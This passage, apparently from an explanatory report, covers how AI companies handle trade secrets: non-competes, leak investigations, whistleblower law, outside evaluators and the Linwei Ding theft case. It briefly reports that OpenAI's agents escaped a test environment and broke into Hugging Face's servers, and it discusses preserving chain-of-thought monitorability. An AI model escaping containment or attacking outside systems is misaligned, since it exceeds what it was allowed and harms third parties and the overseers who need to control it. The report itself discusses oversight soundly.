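Tom's company should require Ines to arrive with none of her old employer's files, including on personal devices and in cloud storage, and to confirm this in writing. If she later finds old experiment notes in her cloud account, she should not open or delete them. She may need her own lawyer. An outside examiner can return the files to her old employer without giving her new one a copy.

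The new employer can check its own systems for files a new hire brought from a former employer. The Sedona Conference suggests investigating if a new hire loads several gigabytes onto a work computer in the first week, and notes that some software companies check where a new employee's code came from before adding it to the shared codebase. An outside lawyer should examine any suspicious file, because if an engineer opens it to see whether it is confidential, the company may have acquired the secret it was trying to avoid.

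For a few months, the company should also keep Ines off the work that overlaps most with her old job. The Sedona Conference proposes letting new hires decline assignments without explaining why, but in AI research a refusal can itself reveal a secret. If Ines refuses to test one data mixture, her new colleagues will guess that it failed at her old company. She should therefore stay out of the whole decision about data mixtures, so that she never has to single one out.

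People tend to relax such restrictions under pressure. Three weeks before a release, a short-staffed manager will ask Ines for help with the data, and she will want to be useful. The restriction needs an end date, and someone other than that manager should have to approve any exception.

### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for a time after leaving. Its main attraction is that an employer can see where a former employee works much more easily than whether she is using something she remembers from her old job.

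Many AI companies can't use non-compete agreements, because section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all of them for employees. North Dakota, Oklahoma and Minnesota have similar bans, although Minnesota's covers only agreements signed since July 2023. Most other states enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope, typically up to one or two years. A California company can't get around the ban by calling everything confidential, since courts have refused to enforce secrecy agreements so broad that they work like non-competes. Attorneys cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets because competition for AI engineers is fierce and AI technology has relatively little intellectual property protection.

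The United States has no national ban on non-compete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted one in 2024, but courts blocked it before it took effect, and the agency voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025). It formally withdrew the rule on 12 February 2026, according to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026). The FTC now pursues individual employers whose non-competes it considers unfair, so state law decides most cases.

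British courts enforce non-competes that reasonably protect a legitimate business interest. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was reportedly holding some AI researchers to non-competes of six to 12 months on their normal salaries (Nolan, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, 2025). TechSpot reported that former employees told Business Insider six months was common for individual contributors on projects such as Gemini, while senior researchers could face a year. Google defended the agreements as standard, but *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (TechRepublic, 2025) reports critics' concern that they may push researchers abroad.

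Paid leave, often called garden leave, works by letting secrets go out of date. If a method that halves training costs is worth about eight months of ordinary progress, six months of leave removes three-quarters of its advantage. A full year seems too long for most methods, particularly if progress is now faster, but it could make sense for a plan or an idea likely to stay valuable for years.

Leave at full pay is expensive enough to discourage employers from overusing it. If researchers earn $1 million a year, six months of leave costs $15 million for 30 leavers and $150 million for 300. Whatever they are paid, researchers also lose time in a field where a year away is a long time. Leave would not stop Ines from talking to Tom at home, though she would have no new secrets to tell him.

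A Californian company could offer Ines three months' pay to stay home before starting her new job, but it probably could not make her accept.

### When a court can block a job without a non-compete

Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, an employer can argue that a former employee can't do a new job without using the employer's secrets, even if nobody has shown that the employee took or intends to reveal anything. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a senior manager who knew PepsiCo's plans for its drinks, accepted a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade, but told PepsiCo that he had an offer and had not accepted it. A federal court in Illinois kept him out of the new job for about five months, and the appeals court agreed.

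A California appeal court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in 2002 because it would impose a non-compete the employee never signed. Maryland's highest court rejected it in 2004. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, courts cannot bar someone from a job outright. They can set conditions on the job, but only with evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just of what the person knows. Employers can still bring claims under state law, so the outcome depends heavily on where they sue.

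If Ines worked in Illinois, her employer could argue that anyone who knows its data mixtures would inevitably draw on them when choosing mixtures for Tom's company. In California, it would need evidence about her conduct, such as copied files. The California approach seems fairer, because the Illinois doctrine penalises people for learning their jobs well and leaves them unpaid while they wait. But the men's lack of candour about their new jobs influenced the judges in both the Redmond and Botticella cases, so resigning honestly protects the employee as well as the employer.

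### Whether mobility helps innovation

Stopping staff from moving to competitors may also slow research. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. He argued that California's refusal to enforce non-competes encouraged engineers to move quickly between employers and to start-ups, whereas Massachusetts law discouraged such moves. This movement spread know-how that no company would have chosen to share.

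The comparison is suggestive but weak, since the two places differ in many other ways. An article from the Cato Institute cites a finding that men in California's computer industry were 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. This finding can't show the law's effect, because the average Californian is subject to the same law.

Later researchers got better evidence by studying states that changed their rules. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied changes made between 1991 and 2014 in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*. When a state made non-competes easier to enforce, its patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, fell by 16–18% on average. The effect lasted at least ten years and was twice as large for patents that built on other companies' work, as one would expect if people who change jobs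 carry ideas with them.

Fewer patents might simply mean that companies were keeping more inventions secret. Johnson and colleagues tested this by looking at drugs and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because rivals can copy a product by examining it. Patents fell there too. Kate Reinmuth and Emma Rockall, interviewed in *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas* (Smith, 2026), reached a similar result from 26 changes in state law, with patenting down about 14% after five years.

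Supporters of non-competes argue that companies will invest more in research if staff can't take the results to a competitor. Johnson and colleagues found that companies did spend more on intangible assets such as research, but produced fewer patents. One reason may be that some inventors end up in the wrong jobs. Mueller (2022) found that inventors whom a non-compete pushed into another industry became 30% less productive.

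None of this measures whether secrets leak. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) tested that more directly in *Clause and Effect* by making about 14,000 offers of short contracts to freelance recruiters. Every contract included a non-disclosure agreement, but only some included a non-compete. The recruiters saw confidential material about one finance firm's candidates and pay, and later had a chance to work for a competitor and share that material. Removing the non-compete increased moves to the competitor by 36–52%, with no detectable increase in leaks.

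The non-compete had no detectable effect on moves until the first firm sent a reminder as the work ended. After the reminder, it discouraged people from moving even in states where it was unenforceable. An employer that mentions an unenforceable non-compete in an exit letter may therefore deter people from taking jobs they are legally free to take.

Recruiters doing an hour's work differ greatly from AI researchers with million-dollar salaries and years of know-how. The experiment also tracked identifiable material, whereas Ines could help a competitor just by saying "I wouldn't bother" at the right time. Ordinary employment provides some weaker evidence. *A Primer on the Economics of Non-Competes* (Starr, 2023) presents research in which banning non-competes did not increase trade secret lawsuits, although employers can sue only over thefts they notice. *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses*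 (Starr, 2026), a review of the wider research, concludes that less restrictive contract terms often seem to protect companies adequately.

### Are frontier AI secrets an exception?

Someone could accept all these findings and still want tighter limits on AI researchers. The patent studies treat faster innovation as a benefit, which people who think AI is advancing too fast may reasonably dispute. When an engineer takes a better way of making disk drives to a competitor, customers get better disk drives, but a training method taken to a competitor might help a less careful company build a dangerous model, or push two companies to race.

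This argument is weakest for model weights, whose theft could do the most damage. Nobody can memorise them, so keeping Ines away from Tom's company for a year would add little to the technical controls that stop her from copying them. The argument is stronger for ideas that are easy to remember, stay useful for a long time and would significantly help a competitor.

Supporters of an exception would need to show that people who change companies often carry such ideas, that the recipients use them less safely, and that paid leave prevents more of this than secrecy agreements and a temporary change of project do. They would also have to weigh the drawbacks of paid leave, which delays the spread of safety knowledge along with everything else and helps the leading companies stay ahead. A researcher who thinks their employer is behaving recklessly may also stay if quitting means a year without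 work.

Supporters of free movement would need to show that AI researchers keep secrets as well as the freelance recruiters did, even though the rewards for leaking are far greater. They would also need evidence that the ideas that spread make AI better or safer overall, rather than mainly speeding up a race.

Google DeepMind might offer a comparison, because it employs researchers in both London and California. If competitors adopted its unpublished methods sooner after hiring from California than from London, that would be evidence that paid leave works. However, researchers in the two places may do different work, which could also explain a difference. Competitors would also have to reveal what they adopted and when, so an independent auditor would probably have to collect the data. Until that data exists, the case for paid leave is reasonable only for the few people who know a company's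 longest-lived secrets, and only if they agree to the leave before they learn those secrets.

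## Investigating leaks without blocking lawful disclosure

When a competitor starts using something that resembles a company's unpublished work, the company will want to know who leaked it. The source may be a former employee, a careless partner or a supplier, or there may have been no leak. Investigators who start with a suspect in mind can ruin an innocent person's career, and a company that treats every outside conversation as a leak may stop its staff from warning anyone about real dangers.

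### Running the investigation

Suppose Ines's employer hears in June that Tom's company is using a data mixture much like one that her team finished in March.

The employer should preserve its records first, because chat and log systems often delete old entries automatically. It should suspend deletion for everyone who worked on the mixture. Suspending it only for Ines would reveal to the IT department whom the employer suspects, and might allow colleagues' records that would clear her to be deleted.

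Next, the investigators should write down exactly what they think leaked. "The data mixture" is too vague, because the idea of adding more computer code late in training is a different secret from the exact proportions. They can then use access logs and meeting invitations to list everyone who knew the secret by June. The list, which might easily reach 60 names, should include contractors, outside evaluators, data suppliers, people who have left and job candidates who heard about it in an interview.

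Before interviewing anyone, investigators should check whether Tom's company could have got the idea honestly. Someone who doesn't know about Ines and Tom should search papers, patents, public code, conference talks and posts by the employer's own staff, and look for signs that Tom's company was working on the idea before March. Anyone who does know about them will be tempted to stop searching too early.

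Investigators should not report to anyone with a stake in the result. If a leak has embarrassed the head of research, or the suspects have criticised that person's decisions, an outside lawyer should run the investigation and report to a committee of the board.

Investigators should first interview people who can explain how the information normally moved, and interview the suspects last. They should tell Ines what the interview is about and that the company's lawyer does not represent her. They should also give her the allegation in writing and a few days to suggest other explanations. The only thing they need to ask about her relationship is whether she discussed the mixture at home.

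California generally bars employers from asking for employees' personal messages unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Even then, an employee's phone may also hold messages to a doctor, a lawyer or a regulator, so it is fairer to have an outside examiner search it for agreed terms and dates and pass on only the matches.

Whoever decides on discipline should not have run the investigation. For each employee, they should decide separately whether a secret left the company, whether the employee passed it on, and whether doing so broke a rule the employee could have known about. Dismissal should require evidence that each of these is more likely than not, which is also the standard of proof in American civil trade secret cases. Breaking a rule about messaging apps does not show that an employee leaked anything.

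The company should then give the employee written reasons and a way to appeal. Writing down the reasons also helps the company, because a manager who cannot name the information or rule at issue may notice that the case is weak.

### Why a similar result is weak evidence

If ten competitors are looking for better data mixtures, and each has a 20% chance of independently finding this one by June, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. Ines's employer should therefore expect to see its idea elsewhere, even if all its staff keep quiet.

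Consider only Tom's company, and suppose that before hearing about the mixture, the employer saw a 2% chance that it had leaked there and a 90% chance that a leak would have led the company to use it. The match then raises the chance of a leak to only about 8%. The chance that Ines leaked it is lower still, because several other people on the list might have been the source.

If Tom's company had only a 1% chance of finding the mixture by itself, the same match would raise the chance of a leak to about 65%. If its version also contained an accidental error from Ines's team, which would otherwise appear perhaps once in 1,000 times, the figure would be about 95%. All these numbers are invented, but they show why investigators should look for odd details that two groups would be unlikely to produce separately. The absence of such details doesn't clear anyone, because people who pass on a secret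 in conversation rarely repeat its typing errors.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an internal investigation. None of the published accounts alleges that they gave secrets to a competitor. The reported suspicion concerned an outside evaluator.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt worked for another research group, Redwood Research, and took part under a contract with METR. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI,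 and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, was more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. Safety researchers often read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes while solving a problem, to check what it is doing. The three had worked together on a 2025 paper about preserving researchers' ability to do this.

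According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt. In September its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then to show their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which relays the same report, says some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt. About a week after the phone request, the company dismissed all three at the same time, according to Rockweew's *Três pesquisadores de segurança da OpenAI demitidos por vazamento contestam versão* (2026).

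#### The company's account

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it published no specifics.

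OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved tool. Summaries of the *Journal*'s report differ on how much this contributed to the dismissals. According to EconoTimes, the company said Signal was not the sole reason, while according to Rockweew, it said Signal was not the reason.

#### The researchers' account

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information. In their 8 October letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the article undermined their effort to get several companies to agree to limits on models that nobody can monitor.

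Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was trying to follow them.

Balesni was working with people at other organisations on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, kept board members and top executives informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

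Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Rockweew reports that OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem. Rockweew also reports that Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to journalists.

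#### The effect on other staff

Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals and the rumours around them have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The evidence for this effect comes from people who had just lost their jobs and had reason to criticise the company. The effect is still plausible, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations are safe. Clear rules for working with outsiders would help OpenAI even if its account is entirely correct.

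#### What remains unknown

The public doesn't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, whether it was secret, or whether Greenblatt was already entitled to see it. He had been inside OpenAI to study the Hugging Face incident, but permission to see records of that attack would not automatically cover the design of Astra. The public also doesn't know who gave The Information its story, which written rules applied in September, or who inside OpenAI made the decision.

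Disappearing messages make these questions harder to answer. Korbak told the *Journal* that they are a routine security practice in technology companies. That is true, so using them is poor evidence of guilt, but it also deprives honest people of records that could clear them. An approved channel that kept a copy of each exchange with METR would have protected both sides.

OpenAI may have good reasons to say little in public, since details could reveal the secret or harm the people concerned. But those reasons don't explain withholding a written allegation from the three, if their account is right. The company had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

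### Disclosures that the law protects

Whistleblower rules often protect someone who reports a danger or a crime to the right authority, even if the report contains trade secrets, but they don't protect anyone for giving a training method to a competitor. The main American rules differ in whom they cover and who may receive the information.

| Rule | Who it protects | Who may receive the information | What it must concern |
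|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | Any individual | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | A suspected violation of law; court filings have no such limit |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a similar colleague with power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
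| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A possible violation of securities law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules |

The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or they can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the act from anyone they failed to notify. But the immunity does not stop an employer from firing someone, and a court may want proof that it applies. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's claim against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because it was not yet clear what the documents were and how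 he meant to use them.

SB 53 protects only some employees from retaliation. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is probably covered, but an engineer who notices the same danger while maintaining servers may not be. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor, but a dangerous model may be legal.

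Neither law would help much in a dispute like OpenAI's. Neither METR nor a newspaper is a government authority. The three researchers didn't need whistleblower protection if they had permission to share the information, and good intentions would probably not have qualified them for it if they lacked permission. SB 53 might protect any of them who had warned their managers about a catastrophic risk, but a company could still dismiss that person for a separate, genuine breach if it showed by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the warning.

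Protecting employees from retaliation also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on their warnings. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees told top executives that the company was not doing enough about security, according to a *New York Times* report published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors of the reports every quarter.

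The SEC's rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the commission fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The Sarbanes-Oxley protections apply to Anthropic's staff now that its shares are listed. Either rule could cover a report that a company exaggerated a model's safety to investors, but they might not cover a report of a danger if the company has told investors nothing false about it.

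The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate and the House in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related dangers or lawbreaking to federal agencies, Congress or their supervisors. It also covers security failures that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI, so it would protect someone who reported that too many people could copy the weights. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

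Contracts can discourage lawful reports even when a company could not legally punish them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company had never taken back such shares and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI then released most former employees from these agreements. In June more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for better whistleblower protection in an open letter described in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

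An AI company should therefore state in its investigation rules that staff may report to regulators, lawyers and lawmakers, and that investigators may not try to identify those who did. If a search of Ines's files turns up a letter to California's attorney general, the investigator should stop reading and pass it to a lawyer outside the investigation. The company can still ask why she copied 10,000 unrelated files on the same day. A report to a regulator rarely requires that many, and the immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover breaking into systems to get them.

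### Sharing between competitors with permission

Staff have less reason to exchange safety findings privately if their employers have an approved way to share them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could undermine a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and worrying new abilities. Ines's employer could use such a channel to warn Tom's company about a weak safety test.

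In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

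The companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests but used the models through their ordinary interfaces, so neither had to hand over weights or training methods. WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but that Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety testing. This type of exchange works well for models already on sale but would be riskier for unreleased ones, because their test scores are secret.

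Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of plans can be evidence of such an agreement. Sharing technical details of a cyberattack carries little risk, and the American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Sharing future prices, researchers' pay, release dates or computing purchases is much riskier, because companies could use the information to compete less. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so companies have less advice about cases in between.

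A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this justification for suppressing competition. AI companies could face the same objection if they agreed to delay releases for safety reasons. An agreement on how to keep a model's reasoning readable, like the one Balesni was working towards, looks more like a technical standard. Courts usually treat such standards more leniently, but the agreement could still restrict what companies build. Companies can reduce the legal risk by having lawyers attend meetings, sending sensitive figures through an independent body that combines them, and asking the Justice Department for its view in advance.

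Casual conversation between friends at two companies is unlikely to amount to an agreement between their employers. But if two executives who are old friends regularly compare release dates, they may create an antitrust problem as well as a leak.

### Evaluators who work inside several companies

Outside evaluators could soon learn more about rival AI companies than almost anyone else. Korbak and colleagues refer to Altman's public commitment on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. In October OpenAI said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. On 2 November it announced a plan for researchers from Cathedral Systems to work with its teams and models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

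METR's investigation gives some idea of what evaluators working inside a company would see. Wijk and colleagues received more than 1,000 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property. The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they believe the extra access greatly strengthened their work. An evaluator who worked inside permanently could notice such gaps sooner, but would also overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety.

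OpenAI's control over publication creates a different problem, because it could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of the terms. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. Wijk and colleagues admit that METR's need for good relations with AI companies influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. The conditions were stricter for an earlier evaluation of GPT-5. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about that model.

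Suppose Priya, the evaluator who shares a house with Sam, spends three months at Ines's company and then moves to Tom's company. Someone there asks her why a model behaves oddly. She suspects the data mixture, because she saw the same behaviour at Ines's company. Answering would leak a secret, but if she keeps quiet, a dangerous fault may stay in the model. With only a confidentiality agreement to guide her, she would have to resolve this by herself.

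The simplest precaution is to keep evaluators who see training methods or roadmaps away from direct competitors for about six months. This requires more people. Separate teams of four for five companies would take 20 people, whereas two teams of four could cover all five in turn. There may not be 20 good candidates, so it may be best to separate only those who see the most valuable secrets. A senior colleague could compare the companies using finished reports, and warn all of them about a shared fault without revealing which company it was first found at.

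American bank examiners offer a precedent for AI evaluators, since they have long worked inside large banks and seen the secrets of competing ones. Federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose what they learn without permission. Senior examiners must also wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they recently examined. AI evaluators mostly work for private organisations, so contracts would have to impose similar rules, and evaluators should be paid during a one-year wait. They should also report job offers, shares and personal ties involving any company they evaluate.

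Evaluators also need protection from the companies. Their contracts should name the employees they may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the channels they should use, so that the employees have written permission for those conversations. Such a contract might have made Korbak's dispute with OpenAI much easier to settle. If a company accuses an evaluator of leaking, someone independent of both organisations should examine the evidence, because the company could otherwise use an accusation to end an inconvenient inspection.

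A company should be able to remove specific trade secrets from a public report, but not embarrassing conclusions. The METR report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that the text did not disclose. Other evaluators should copy this safeguard. Evaluators should also be free to warn the government of an urgent danger without the company's approval. Officials can receive the unredacted evidence in confidence, so it need not reach the company's competitors.

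## Proving theft in court

An internal investigation can justify reassigning or dismissing someone, but only a court can order a competitor to stop using a secret or send a thief to prison. Courts require evidence for every part of a claim, and they judge the employee who took a secret separately from the company that hired them. In the AI cases so far, claims against the employee have been easier to prove than claims against the company.

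### What each law requires

An American company that loses a secret usually sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act or a similar state law. Federal prosecutors can bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers ordinary theft of trade secrets in section 1832 and theft meant to benefit a foreign government in section 1831.

| | Defend Trade Secrets Act | Section 1832 (theft) | Section 1831 (economic espionage) |
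|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The secret's owner | Prosecutors | Prosecutors |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| What the person did | Acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent | Took, copied, passed on or received the secret without permission | The same |
| What the person knew or intended | Knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came from improper means or a breach of confidence | Meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and meant or expected to harm the owner | Meant or expected to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls |
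| Consequences | Court orders and damages, plus up to twice the damages again for malicious theft | Up to 10 years in prison per count | Up to 15 years in prison per count |

All three protect only information that meets the legal definition of a trade secret. A competitor that works out the same idea independently has done nothing wrong.

Ines's complaint to Tom over dinner about the failed data mixture would not be a crime under either section, because she did not mean to benefit anyone or harm her employer. Her employer might have a civil claim against her for disclosing the failure, though few employers would sue over a careless remark. Tom did nothing unlawful by listening. If he repeats what she told him at work, he may be misappropriating a secret, because he has reason to know it is confidential.

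### The Google engineer with two other jobs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of chips together to train AI models. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. That month he began uploading Google's files to a personal account. He accepted the Rongshu job, left it in April 2023 and then built his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reports that Google knew nothing about his work as a founder.

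By April 2023, a former Google engineer had taken more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. They were among the 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages he took in total, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

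Ding pasted text and screenshots into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software relied on. The software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, too many for anyone to find the PDFs by reading the records.

In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator asked him by video call whether he had another job or was looking for one, and he said no. He was in China raising money at the time, while an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office in California. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

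Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access about an hour later, nineteen months after the first upload. The company's own monitoring had found only the 66 files, though The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits it with detecting the theft.

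Google could have found the tie more easily than the theft. The start-up programme that ran the event had published a profile of Ding, including his work at Google, the day after his talk. His laptop was also connecting from China while his badge was in California. Google should have examined his devices before asking him to sign the statement, which may have done harm because Google was asking a suspect to confirm that he had destroyed the evidence.

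At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had already described much of the technology in patents and had marked even a cartoon "Confidential". Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes one of them comparing the documents to single pieces of a complex puzzle. The jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. The lawyers' point about the cartoon was still fair, and an AI company that marks everything confidential gives future defendants the same argument.

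Ding's lawyers also told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. Section 1832 covers copying a secret with the necessary intent, so he could be convicted even if this was true, and prosecutors did not have to show that Zhisuan had built anything with Google's technology. In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

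According to the trial record, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell his staff about an internal Google library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once someone had left the job. He was right about general skills, but a trade secret is still protected when someone has memorised it.

### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

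Ding had earlier argued that economic espionage under section 1831 required a foreign government to be involved in the theft, and that he had never disclosed anything. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria rejected both arguments because the section requires only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

But the thief must have that state of mind at the time of the theft, and the case failed on this point. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023. The evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December 2023, when he met potential state-owned partners and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai.

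To address this gap, prosecutors argued that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start, which Chhabria called a "real stretch". They also pointed out that in December 2023, after those contacts, Ding had downloaded the files from his personal account to his own computer. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury that this download was a theft in itself.

On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that even the later evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he saw no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

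His reasoning is convincing. State bodies are important customers for computing companies in China, so if later wanting to sell to them were enough to prove espionage, almost anyone who took secrets to a Chinese start-up would be guilty of it.

The Justice Department's announcement and The Wire China's account describe Ding as guilty of economic espionage, but both predate the ruling. His convictions are now for seven counts of theft.

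On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and two years of supervised release. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal. If the department wins, the appeal court can restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

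In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in it. The department used a law against significant theft of American trade secrets, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The sanctions do not revive the espionage case, because the department can impose them without a jury verdict.

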